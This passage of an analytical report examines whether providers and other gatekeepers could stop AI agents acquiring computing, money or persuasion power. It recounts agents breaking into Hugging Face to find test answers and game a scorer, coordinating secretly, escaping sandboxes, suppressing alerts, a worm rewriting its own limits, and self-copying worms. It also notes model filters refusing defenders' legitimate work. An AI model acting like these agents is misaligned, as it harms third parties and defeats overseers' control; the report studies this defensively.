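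In another test, a model had to spread through eight simulated Android devices with deliberately weakened security. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, set up a much smaller model on all eight devices in four of five trials, and on seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, too much for the devices, and ran on a separate server. None of the smaller open-weight models, including those that fitted on the devices, could complete the task without its help.

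Even a very large collection of TV boxes would provide little computing power. Anthropic estimated that the Kimwolf botnet, which had infected more than two million devices at its peak, could then do about as much AI work as 40 H100s, a common data-centre GPU. Renting those GPUs would cost roughly $100 to $160 an hour at the prices that Air and colleagues give. A harmful agent that could rent computers would have little reason to hijack two million TV boxes, so in this case cloud companies would deprive it of something valuable by refusing to serve it.

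Each copy would also be slow to make. Anthropic estimates that a small model running on these boxes would need 28 to 51 hours to set itself up on a new device, and a somewhat larger one 71 to 150 hours. But the copies would work at the same time, so if their number doubled every 28 hours, it would pass two million in under four weeks. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 years at the 28-hour rate, which makes the threat sound more remote than it is because the total adds together the time spent by every copy. Spreading this way would require a model that could copy itself unaided on such weak hardware, which no model in Anthropic's tests could do.

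Slow copying gives defenders a chance to intervene. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. In that time, a copy making one-hour attempts one after another could make 240, while a copy on a TV box could make between one and eight. But few people check a TV box for intruders, so a copy there might last much longer.

The obstacle may not last long. Anthropic projects that a model with around 30 billion parameters could become capable enough by the end of 2026, though it would still be very slow on a TV box. Copies might also learn from earlier ones. *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, reports that the success rate in one of Anthropic's tests rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent when new copies received records of what earlier copies had done. The formula assumes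 a fixed success rate, so it would underestimate a program that improved like this.

In The Herald's *Anthropic warns of AI 'worms' spreading across smart gadgets* (2026), the computer scientist Varun Chandrasekaran calls the research unsurprising but cautions that nobody has independently verified it. Anthropic itself says fully autonomous self-copying AI does not yet exist.

### Who could stop such a program

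The table applies the input test to a self-copying program that is already spreading. The owners of the hijacked machines pay for the hardware, electricity and internet connection without being asked for their consent.

| Input | Where the program gets it | Who agreed to supply it | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | An earlier copy, or a public download site | The publisher, once, to everybody | A download site can block new downloads, but not copying between machines |
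| Supporting software | An earlier copy, or free public collections | The people who published it, to everybody | The sites that host it, for new downloads only |
| The first computer | Whoever releases the program | That person, and perhaps a cloud company | Either of them, but only before other copies exist |
| Further computers | Break-ins | Nobody | The owners, or a cloud company if the machine is rented |
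| Internet connections | The owners' internet providers | The providers, for the owners' use | The providers |

Download sites matter slightly more than the table suggests. In a minority of Palisade's successful runs, the agent, without being told to, downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, instead of copying it from the first machine. Hugging Face could refuse such downloads if it recognised them, but agents could still copy the model from the first machine, as they did in most of the successful runs.

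Guan and colleagues conclude that even perfect controls by AI companies would be "structurally irrelevant" to halting their worm. This is right about companies that sell access to models, since the worm never uses their services. The researchers deliberately kept it from using any stolen access to commercial models. But cloud companies rent out some of the hijacked machines and can switch them off. Checking who the customer is won't help them find these machines, because the customer is genuine and has usually paid. They would have to notice that a machine was behaving strangely.

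Defenders could detect a spreading program, at least in principle, because it moves very large files and makes GPUs work hard, but plenty of legitimate AI work does too. The Toronto worm left recognisable traces because its designers made no attempt to hide it.

Rules built into the program offer little protection. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* reports that the Toronto worm found a list of forbidden addresses in its own code and rewrote it without being told to. The researchers had expected this kind of trouble and enforced their limits from outside the machines the worm could control.

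The owners of computers and the people who run their networks therefore have to do most of the work. Guan and colleagues recommend that organisations use AI tools to look for their own weaknesses, fix known flaws quickly and limit which machines can contact one another. For household devices, Anthropic says manufacturers and internet providers would have to work together. Removing one copy isn't enough, because the others keep running and may retake a machine after its owner has cleaned it.

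A worm can die out even if some owners don't protect their machines, whereas one careless bank can undo the refusals of all the others. In the example where each copy makes 3.3 new ones, the program stops growing once owners have protected about 70 per cent of the suitable machines within its reach. Protecting a machine that can run the model helps more than protecting one that can't, so GPU owners could make the most difference.

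## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the public library of AI models, without anyone telling them to. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well they could exploit weaknesses in software. During the test they reached the internet, which OpenAI had not intended, and went looking for the test's answers. The agents chose their own target and found much of what they needed as they went, whereas in the PaperCut campaign a person had chosen the target and supplied the computers.

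### Four and a half days

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents, according to its reconstruction, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The actions ran from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, an average of nearly three a minute. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents reached the systems that serve Hugging Face's users on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. By then, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of its code.

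OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on the test. About 1,200 of them found one another on a message board that agents had improvised on one of OpenAI's internal services, and roughly 700 eventually joined the attack. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports these figures, which come from an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

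In the test, ExploitGym, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a program. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents suspected that Hugging Face might host the solutions. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task. They spent the following days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept it.

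### What the agents used

The table applies the input test to the main resources.

| Input | Who supplied it | Did the supplier know? | Could the supplier have refused? | Did money change hands? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power to run the models | OpenAI | It knew about the test, not the attack | Yes, by stopping the test | No new payment, since OpenAI was already running the test |
| Labour | Other OpenAI agents | At least one recognised the attack as malicious | Yes, and that one did | No |
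| The first credentials | Whoever had exposed them online | No | Nobody asked, but the owners could have cancelled them | No |
| A computer outside OpenAI | A customer of the cloud company Modal | No | Nobody asked, but the customer could have required a login | Perhaps, for the customer's own use |
| Storage and messages | Hugging Face's public pages and other free web services | Not at first | Yes, by closing accounts or deleting files | No |
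| Further credentials and servers | Hugging Face | Not until it detected the break-in | Nobody asked | No |

Computing power was probably the most valuable item. OpenAI gave each agent a budget for reasoning, sometimes far larger than any it offers customers. Axios reports that the agent that created the message board passed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources as its own budget ran down. A limit on each agent therefore didn't limit the group very much. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models to analyse what the agents had done, which gives a rough idea of what such reasoning is worth. That figure comes from a reader's comment on LessWrong, a discussion forum where the investigators also posted their report.

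The successor also assigned jobs to other agents, and the group developed its own rules for managing them. A human criminal who wanted 700 skilled helpers would have had to pay or persuade them, and some might have gone to the police. The group could recruit from agents that OpenAI had already set to work. However, one agent that came across the operation stayed out of it, reasoning, "This is malicious activity, I should avoid it."

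On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face and posted them on the message board for the other agents. By then the agents also had an exposed credential for an account at another company, which OpenAI's report calls Organization 1. They used that account for storage from 9 to 13 July.

These credentials show a weakness in know-your-customer checks. Verifying identity at sign-up doesn't stop an intruder from taking over an existing account. Even if Hugging Face and Organization 1 had verified everyone who opened an account, the 15 account holders could all have passed, and the agents would still have come in under their names. It would have been more useful to search public pages for exposed credentials and cancel them, and Hugging Face was well placed to do this for credentials on its own site.

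The agents' outside base was a computing service that a Modal customer had left open to the public. Shivam, in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, compares it to an empty office that the agents turned into a temporary headquarters. The comparison slightly understates what the agents did. Anyone could use the service without logging in, but an agent also took full control of the customer's rented environment. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. It had no reason to close the account, just as a cloud company has none when a worm hijacks a customer's machine.

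The agents sent data and instructions through free services, including sites where anyone can paste text. They also used public pages on Hugging Face, so the company hosted part of the attack. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* (2026), written by a security firm, describes two such collections of files. The firm catalogued 544 items that the agents had uploaded in under nine hours, and it retrieved 510 of them. An outsider could therefore see a good deal of the agents' working material, but only someone already looking for it would have known what it was.

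Neither OpenAI's account of the intrusion nor Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) records a purchase by any agent. The evidence has gaps. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes that the outside investigators had too much material to read unaided and that the logs had missed some of the activity. Readers on LessWrong also objected that OpenAI had limited the investigation to the events of 7 to 13 July and to a fixed list of questions, and that the investigators could not query the model that did most of the work. The agents could have made an unrecorded purchase, but it is hard to see why they would have needed to, since the published accounts explain where each main resource came from.

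The agents don't seem to have relied on persuading people either. They considered deceiving people into helping them, but the agent that had found the 14 credentials vetoed the plan, according to another comment on LessWrong.

### Who could have stopped the attack

Banks and payment firms could not have stopped the agents by refusing to serve them, because the agents had nothing to pay for. The operators of the free services could have closed accounts and deleted files, but they would have had to notice the agents first. OpenAI did not arrange for public material to be removed from the Organization 1 account until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. Even closing that account quickly might not have achieved much, because the agents had credentials for more than a dozen others and some of the services they used required no account.

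OpenAI was in a much better position to refuse, because every agent ran on its computers. It also had warnings. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the test, and they worked out that agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service, and took it offline. It made some repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand why the message board mattered.

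Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was under way. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attacker had affected its data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents might be to blame until 20 July, after a separate alert.

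Hugging Face's security staff ended the intrusion without help from the agents' owner, after an AI system that sorts the company's security alerts flagged the break-in. The staff closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials that the agents had taken. They did this within about two and a half days of the agents' entry, well under the 10-day median for detection that Air and colleagues cite. They might have been quicker if 11 July had not been a Saturday. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a member of staff within minutes on any day.

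AI companies refused only the victim in this case. Hugging Face's staff wanted to use leading commercial models to analyse the attack, which meant submitting many of the attacker's commands. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the staff ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own computers instead.

Narayanan and Kapoor described the same difficulty with persuasive emails. The refusal did Hugging Face little harm because it had the equipment and expertise to run a very large model itself. A school or a small business might have had no alternative. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models, but it advises other defenders to have their own model ready before an attack.

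### What the agents still depended on

The agents were trying to do well on a test, so the case can show only a limited amount about agents that want power. Along the way they gained things a power-seeking agent would value, such as administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers and credentials for its cloud accounts. OpenAI's account of the intrusion does not describe any agent using these to earn money, rent computers or install a copy of its own model elsewhere.

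Such a copy would have been difficult to run. OpenAI says the research model behind most of the attack is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that drove the remaining agents. The servers the agents reached at Hugging Face were for processing datasets and probably could not have run a model of that size. The agents had found a way to act without sellers, but they still depended on OpenAI to run them. If OpenAI had stopped the test on 11 July, nothing would have been left to direct the attack.

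That meant OpenAI could switch everything off, but finding it all took more than a week. It began stopping the tests on 20 July. By 23 July its staff had reported shutting down everything running on that family of models, but on 29 July they found another version still in use.

Switching off an agent also leaves behind whatever it has stored, so cleaning up after an agent is as important as stopping it. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on OpenAI's internal service. They used these to regain administrator access without having to repeat the earlier agents' work.

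OpenAI argues that the agents it sells are much less likely to behave like this. It ran the test without its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It later found that restoring the software and standing instructions that customers get with ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had a second model review records of the agents' actions during the attack, and reports that it would have flagged many of them. These are the company's own results, and it calls some of them preliminary. They are reassuring about customers who use the products as intended, but they are little guide to what could happen when someone runs an open-weight model, because that person can leave such safeguards out.

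### Other incidents and the California lawsuit

Agents from other developers have also entered systems without permission. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reported that Anthropic had traced the breaches to badly configured tests going back to April. One of its models was responsible for a malicious package that ran on 15 systems. The package was on PyPI, a public collection of software, so part of the attack went through a free sharing service, as at Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR documented dozens more cases of misbehaving agents across the major AI companies.

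On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the intrusion. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cautions that this does not mean 80 successful attacks. The incidents in the complaint involve the software collection RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, among others.

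One of them bears directly on how far owners can rely on their control of an agent. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent in a training run allegedly got out of its isolated environment and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until staff intervened. Bonta also cites an early October report by OpenAI that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An owner who learns of trouble only through such alerts may not know when to use the off switch.

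Kraakman argues for gatekeepers when penalties cannot deter the wrongdoer. California, by contrast, assumes that penalties can deter a developer that is easy to find and has plenty of money. It is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation the state proves. Those penalties would be trivial for OpenAI unless the court counted a very large number of violations, so the order to change its practices would probably matter more.

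OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier said it notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

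## Computing power that someone else pays for

A company that sells access to AI models or rents out computers knows which account each request comes from, but not who sent it. The Hugging Face agents exploited this by using exposed credentials. An intruder who gets into a paying customer's account has computing power for as long as the account works, without having to hijack a machine to run a model.

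### The key stolen from METR

Outsiders stole an API key from METR in March, four months before the Hugging Face intrusion that METR helped investigate. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request so that the provider knows which account to charge. According to METR (2026), the key was on a server that a researcher had rented, and a fault had left the server open to the internet for several days. The thieves used the key for about three weeks and consumed credits worth approximately $600,000. METR distinguishes this theft by external attackers from cases of AI agents breaking out of its tests.

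One stolen key gave the thieves nearly $1,200 worth of AI an hour. The two million devices in the Kimwolf botnet could together do about as much AI work as GPUs that rent for $100 to $160 an hour. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the price of using a model also covers the developer's other costs and its profit. Even so, the key probably gave the thieves more computing power than the whole botnet would have.

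Nobody noticed, partly because METR routinely runs large tests that make huge numbers of requests. Its staff were also used to odd error messages that turned out to mean nothing, and its usage dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that had exceeded the provider's limits. METR never received an alarming bill because the developer had given it the credits free, and it couldn't then set a spending limit on this kind of key. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* points out that the $600,000 was the commercial value of the credits rather than a direct financial loss.

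METR eventually realised that the extra use did not come from any of its tests. It traced the source, replaced the credentials on the server and told the developer.

The key gave access only to models already on public sale. METR keeps credentials for unreleased models, and for models without their usual safeguards, behind stricter barriers. In May, other attackers probed METR's public systems, making heavy use of AI agents. They may have been looking for access to leading models. After a tip-off, METR switched off nearly all its public services while it investigated. It found no indication that these attackers had reached any private data.

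### What a check at sign-up can establish

As with the accounts that the Hugging Face agents took over, a stricter know-your-customer check would not have helped. METR would have rightly passed, and the developer would not have learned from the check who was using METR's key in March.

Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* cites a warning from NIST, the US standards agency, that long-lived API keys do not prove the identity of whoever presents them. When someone uses a stolen key, the provider sees a valid key and charges the account. A check at sign-up (the "bouncer", in Zittrain's terms) doesn't catch this, so the provider also needs to monitor what the client does afterwards (the "chaperone").

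Most customers would feel such a theft much more than METR did. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month on Google's AI services. In February 2026 someone allegedly used their key to run up an $82,314 bill in two days. Google replied that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials. The developers feared that paying even a third of the bill could make them insolvent.

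The table compares these thefts with two other ways of getting computing power at someone else's expense.

| Route | Whose account was it? | Who bore the cost? | Would a strict identity check at sign-up have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's key | METR's | The developer that had donated the credits | No, METR was a genuine customer |
| The Mexican team's key | The team's | The team, unless Google reduced the bill | No, the team was a genuine customer |
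| Hijacked cloud accounts | The victim organisation's | The victim | No, the victim was a genuine customer |
| Mass sign-ups for free trials | The attackers', under false identities | The provider | Yes, if it detected the false identities |

### The trade in stolen access

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, looks more broadly at how attackers misuse AI. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) quotes the group as calling the cost of premium models and computing "one of the primary barriers" for attackers who want to use AI. This is evidence in favour of gatekeepers, because having to pay holds some attackers back, but the cost also gives attackers a reason to steal access to models and computing.

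The average asking price for an AI account more than doubled during 2026, Biometric Update reports, and Google saw more buyers and more sellers. Demand may have grown faster than supply. Stolen accounts may also have become more valuable because the models improved, and buyers didn't necessarily pay the asking price. But attackers would have little reason to pay more for somebody else's account if they could easily get all the AI they wanted under their own names.

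Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that one criminal group specialises in collecting credentials for AI tools and selling them to other groups. Other sellers keep the account and charge others to use it. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, which covers Google's November report, describes underground services that pass their customers' requests to powerful models without authorisation. The AI company may have checked the account holder carefully, but it has never dealt with the thief or the thief's customers.

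AI agents also help attackers steal. In the second quarter of 2026, Google investigated an attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of AI agents there. In under six hours, the attacker planned, built and ran a campaign that collected thousands of other people's credentials. The agents searched for weaknesses and fixed problems as they arose, without further human help. Because they worked from the victim's systems, their traffic appeared to come from a legitimate organisation.

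The attacker had built all this with an AI coding chatbot, whose provider could have refused to help. The cloud company could also have suspended the victim's account, but only if it had noticed something wrong within a few hours.

Google separately found a server on which attackers were sorting, testing and managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. It is unclear how many still worked. Even a small share could supply a lot of computing power, some of which an attacker could use to look for more credentials.

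People started these operations and stood to gain from them. In September, Google had not yet seen attackers run a fully autonomous operation against real targets. By November, it was describing software that found and exploited weaknesses without human involvement, in activity aimed at websites in France. An agent acting for itself could use stolen access in the same way, although none of these reports describes one doing so.

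### Inheriting hijacked machines

A stolen API key usually lets the thief use the provider's model under the provider's terms, but an intruder in a cloud account may be able to rent machines in the victim's name and run any model on them. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that in April 2026 an attacker used hijacked cloud accounts to rent powerful GPUs at the victims' expense.

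Another attacker, a group linked to China, broke into North American research institutions and set up open-weight models in their cloud accounts. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen* says the purpose was to get around blocks on commercial AI services. The blocks presumably meant extra work for the group and perhaps a weaker model, but the group could still use AI.

People can buy hijacked machines from whoever broke into them. IT-Administrator reports a growing underground trade in hijacked computing power, and in 2010 spammers could already buy hijacked computers cheaply by the thousand. The buyer still needs a seller to agree, but the seller is a criminal with no reason to run a know-your-customer check, and a buyer turned away by one seller can try another.

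An agent without money might take over access that someone had left unprotected. Google could see what was on the server with the 23,800 secrets because the server was exposed to the internet, and others might have seen it too. At OpenAI, later agents used keys and code that earlier agents had left behind to regain control of an internal service.

Inherited machines would most help a model that has trouble breaking in. In Palisade's tests of self-copying, such machines would probably have helped Qwen3.6-27B but not Claude Opus 4, which had difficulty only after it had broken in.

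Inherited access may not last long, however. An owner who discovers one intruder and rebuilds the machine will probably remove the others too. The first intruder may already have drawn attention, especially by using the machine heavily. Inheriting access saves an agent the work of breaking in, but the machine may still lack a suitable GPU.

### Mass abuse of free trials

Cloud companies often let new customers try a service before paying. A group in South Africa used such offers to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning digital money by running long calculations on computers. Researchers named the campaign PurpleUrchin, and Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* calls the practice "freejacking".

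When the security company Sysdig exposed the campaign in October 2022, it had found about 30 accounts on the software-hosting site GitHub, 2,000 on the cloud platform Heroku and 900 on a similar service called Buddy. Sysdig had not previously seen abuse of free accounts on that scale, according to TechTarget. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, later found that the group behind the campaign had created more than 130,000 fake accounts, as Computer Weekly reports. At its busiest, the group opened three to five GitHub accounts a minute, according to The Hacker News' *Freejacking Campaign* (2023). At that pace, creating 130,000 accounts would take 18 to 30 days.

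Besides using free offers, the group signed up for paid services with stolen or fake cards, used the services until the provider cut it off, and left unpaid bills that in some cases came close to $200 per account. If every account had left a bill that large, the total would have been about $26 million, but the real figure was probably much lower.

Mining was a wasteful use of these machines. According to the forum post *Purpleurchin Cryptocurrency Miners Scouring free GitHub, Heroku accounts*, a Sysdig researcher estimated that each unit of the cryptocurrency Monero the attackers mined would cost a provider more than $100,000. One Monero was then worth $146, so the group earned about 15 cents for every $100 it cost the provider.

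An agent that needed to run programs could get more value from trial machines because it would use the computing directly. Even thousands of small machines might not do much AI work, though, as Anthropic's test with TV boxes showed. Free accounts would be more useful for storing files, running ordinary software or sending requests to a model running elsewhere.

Many providers had already changed their free trials because of earlier abuse, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *The discovery of a massive cryptomining operation leveraging GitHub Actions*. PurpleUrchin grew despite those changes. AI companies have since faced similar abuse. @IT's *未知の脆弱性をAIが暴き出す Googleが警告する「完全自律型サイバー攻撃時代」の幕開け*, a Japanese account of Google's May 2026 report, says that attackers automate sign-ups and run many accounts together to get anonymous access to premium AI plans. It adds that providers must now tighten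 identity checks and get better at spotting abnormal use.

### Monitoring as a form of gatekeeping

Providers can limit the damage from a stolen account because they can see how much each account uses, cap its spending, investigate sudden changes and cancel its keys. They have an advantage over the owner of one machine infected by a worm, because a stolen key stops working everywhere as soon as the provider cancels it. When Google found a group linked to China using its Gemini models to design an attack system, it disabled the accounts and other assets involved.

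A thief's take from one account is roughly the rate of use multiplied by the time before somebody stops it. The METR thieves averaged about $29,000 a day for three weeks. Whoever used the Mexican team's key averaged about $41,000 a day, but for only two days.

A spending cap would have prevented most of the loss in the Mexican case. If Google had halted the account at $1,800, ten times its usual monthly spending, the theft would have ended in just over an hour at its average rate, and the team would have saved about $80,500. One of the developers similarly suggested that providers stop or verify charges once use becomes abnormal. However, an automatic halt would sometimes cut off an honest customer whose new product had suddenly become popular.

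The same rule would probably not have helped METR, because a cap at ten times its normal use would have been enormous and the theft might never have reached it. The accounts with the most computing power to steal are often those where heavy use looks normal. Since the theft, METR has added spending alerts where it can and started to monitor its keys for unusual use. An alert still only helps if someone takes it seriously, and METR's staff had learned, for understandable reasons, to ignore strange errors.

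Caps also apply to each account separately, so someone with many accounts can get around them. If 1 per cent of the 23,800 secrets on the attackers' server were working AI keys, each with a cap of $100 a day, they would supply $23,800 worth of AI a day. That is not far below what the METR thieves averaged with a single uncapped key. To catch this, a provider would have to notice that hundreds of apparently unrelated customers were behaving alike, while seeing only the keys for its own service.

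Incentives matter here as they did with the spammers' banks. When attackers abuse a free trial, the provider pays for the computing, so it has good reason to intervene. When someone steals a customer's key, the provider can bill the customer. Making providers absorb part of such losses would give them more reason to halt suspicious use early, although it might also make customers less careful with their keys. Incentives don't explain everything, though, because the developer that gave METR its credits bore the cost of the theft, which still went on for three weeks.

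Monitoring is a much greater obstacle to an agent that is trying to keep running than to one that needs to finish a single job. To keep running, an agent would have to keep finding new accounts as providers closed the old ones, and each theft would be another chance for someone to notice. A single job might need very little stolen computing power. Six hours at the METR thieves' average rate comes to about $7,000 of AI use, and a credential-gathering campaign on the scale that Google described could be over before anyone looked at the account.

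Credentials that expire quickly would help even when nobody is watching. NIST recommends that AI agents' credentials last only as long as a task requires and work only for the intended recipient. A thief who copied such a credential might be able to use it for minutes or hours instead of weeks. The protection is weaker against an intruder who controls the customer's own system, since that system may keep requesting new credentials for as long as the intruder stays there.

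## Persuasion by AI systems

The agents that broke into Hugging Face considered deceiving people into helping them, but did not do so. To persuade people, an agent would need a message, an audience and a way to reach that audience. It can write the message itself and could post it from a free forum account. Sometimes the audience comes to the AI, since hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week.

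Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that running the model for one persuasive conversation costs about five cents. At that price, the $7,000 worth of AI that METR's thieves used in an average six hours would pay for 140,000 conversations, though finding that many people willing to talk would be much harder.

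### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding comparison of AI with human persuaders. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 6,923 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

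In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal by text with either a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how much further opinions moved among participants who discussed the proposal than in the control group.

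| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary Prolific workers | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
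| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, about eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved opinions by about 13 points on average, more than any of the human groups did. The debaters included four world champions and had chosen the topics themselves. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups.

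The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The 4.1 in the table's last row comes from analysing each experiment separately. By that method, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching, so the table understates how much they narrowed the gap.

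AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When held to roughly human length and speed, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Even with those limits, an AI could talk to thousands of people at once, an advantage the experiment didn't measure.

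### What a bank would see

In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after the conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers told to explain what individual donations achieve.

Participants who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and the donors gave more. Over its 1,528 conversations, it raised about £325 more than the charity would otherwise have received. But participants could give only from a £1 bonus they had just been promised, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much AI could persuade people to give from their savings.

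An AI agent could direct money to a cause without holding any itself, by persuading people to donate. If someone it persuaded gave by card, the bank would see a genuine customer paying a lawful charity, and a know-your-customer check on either of them would find nothing wrong. The AI would have no part in the payment and no account for the bank to close.

The agent would need an account only to receive the money itself, and someone might agree to receive it on the agent's behalf. Collecting donations from the public would expose the agent to investigators, as card sales exposed the spam pharmacies.

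### Size, training and accuracy

Larger models are more persuasive, but how developers train them matters more. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) tested how well 19 models persuaded 76,977 British participants on 707 political issues. Training a model with ten times as much computing power made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because of later training.

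A small model can also be made about as persuasive as a larger one. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose the replies sent by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Giving models personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average, much less than many people fear.

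Asking models to focus on facts and evidence raised their average persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, but made some of them less accurate. With these instructions, 62 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people are persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

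Participants were poor at spotting the false claims. In the comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that it had lied. A platform that removed every false claim would prevent people from being misinformed, but an AI could still be very persuasive if it had enough true claims to make.

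*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that instructions to use facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT much less persuasive. Overall, the models tested did better than real campaign advertisements. On whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, AI raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. In the earlier study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than such advertisements.

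### How long the effects last

Most of the persuasive effect fades within months. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is not distinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

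More of the effect remained in studies with shorter follow-ups. In the *Science* study, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, 57 per cent remained after five weeks. These studies used different models and questions, so the figures don't give a single rate of decline.

An AI agent would have to keep talking to people to change public opinion permanently, but to get a donation, a signature or someone's approval, it would need the persuasive effect to last only until the person acted.

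### Finding an audience

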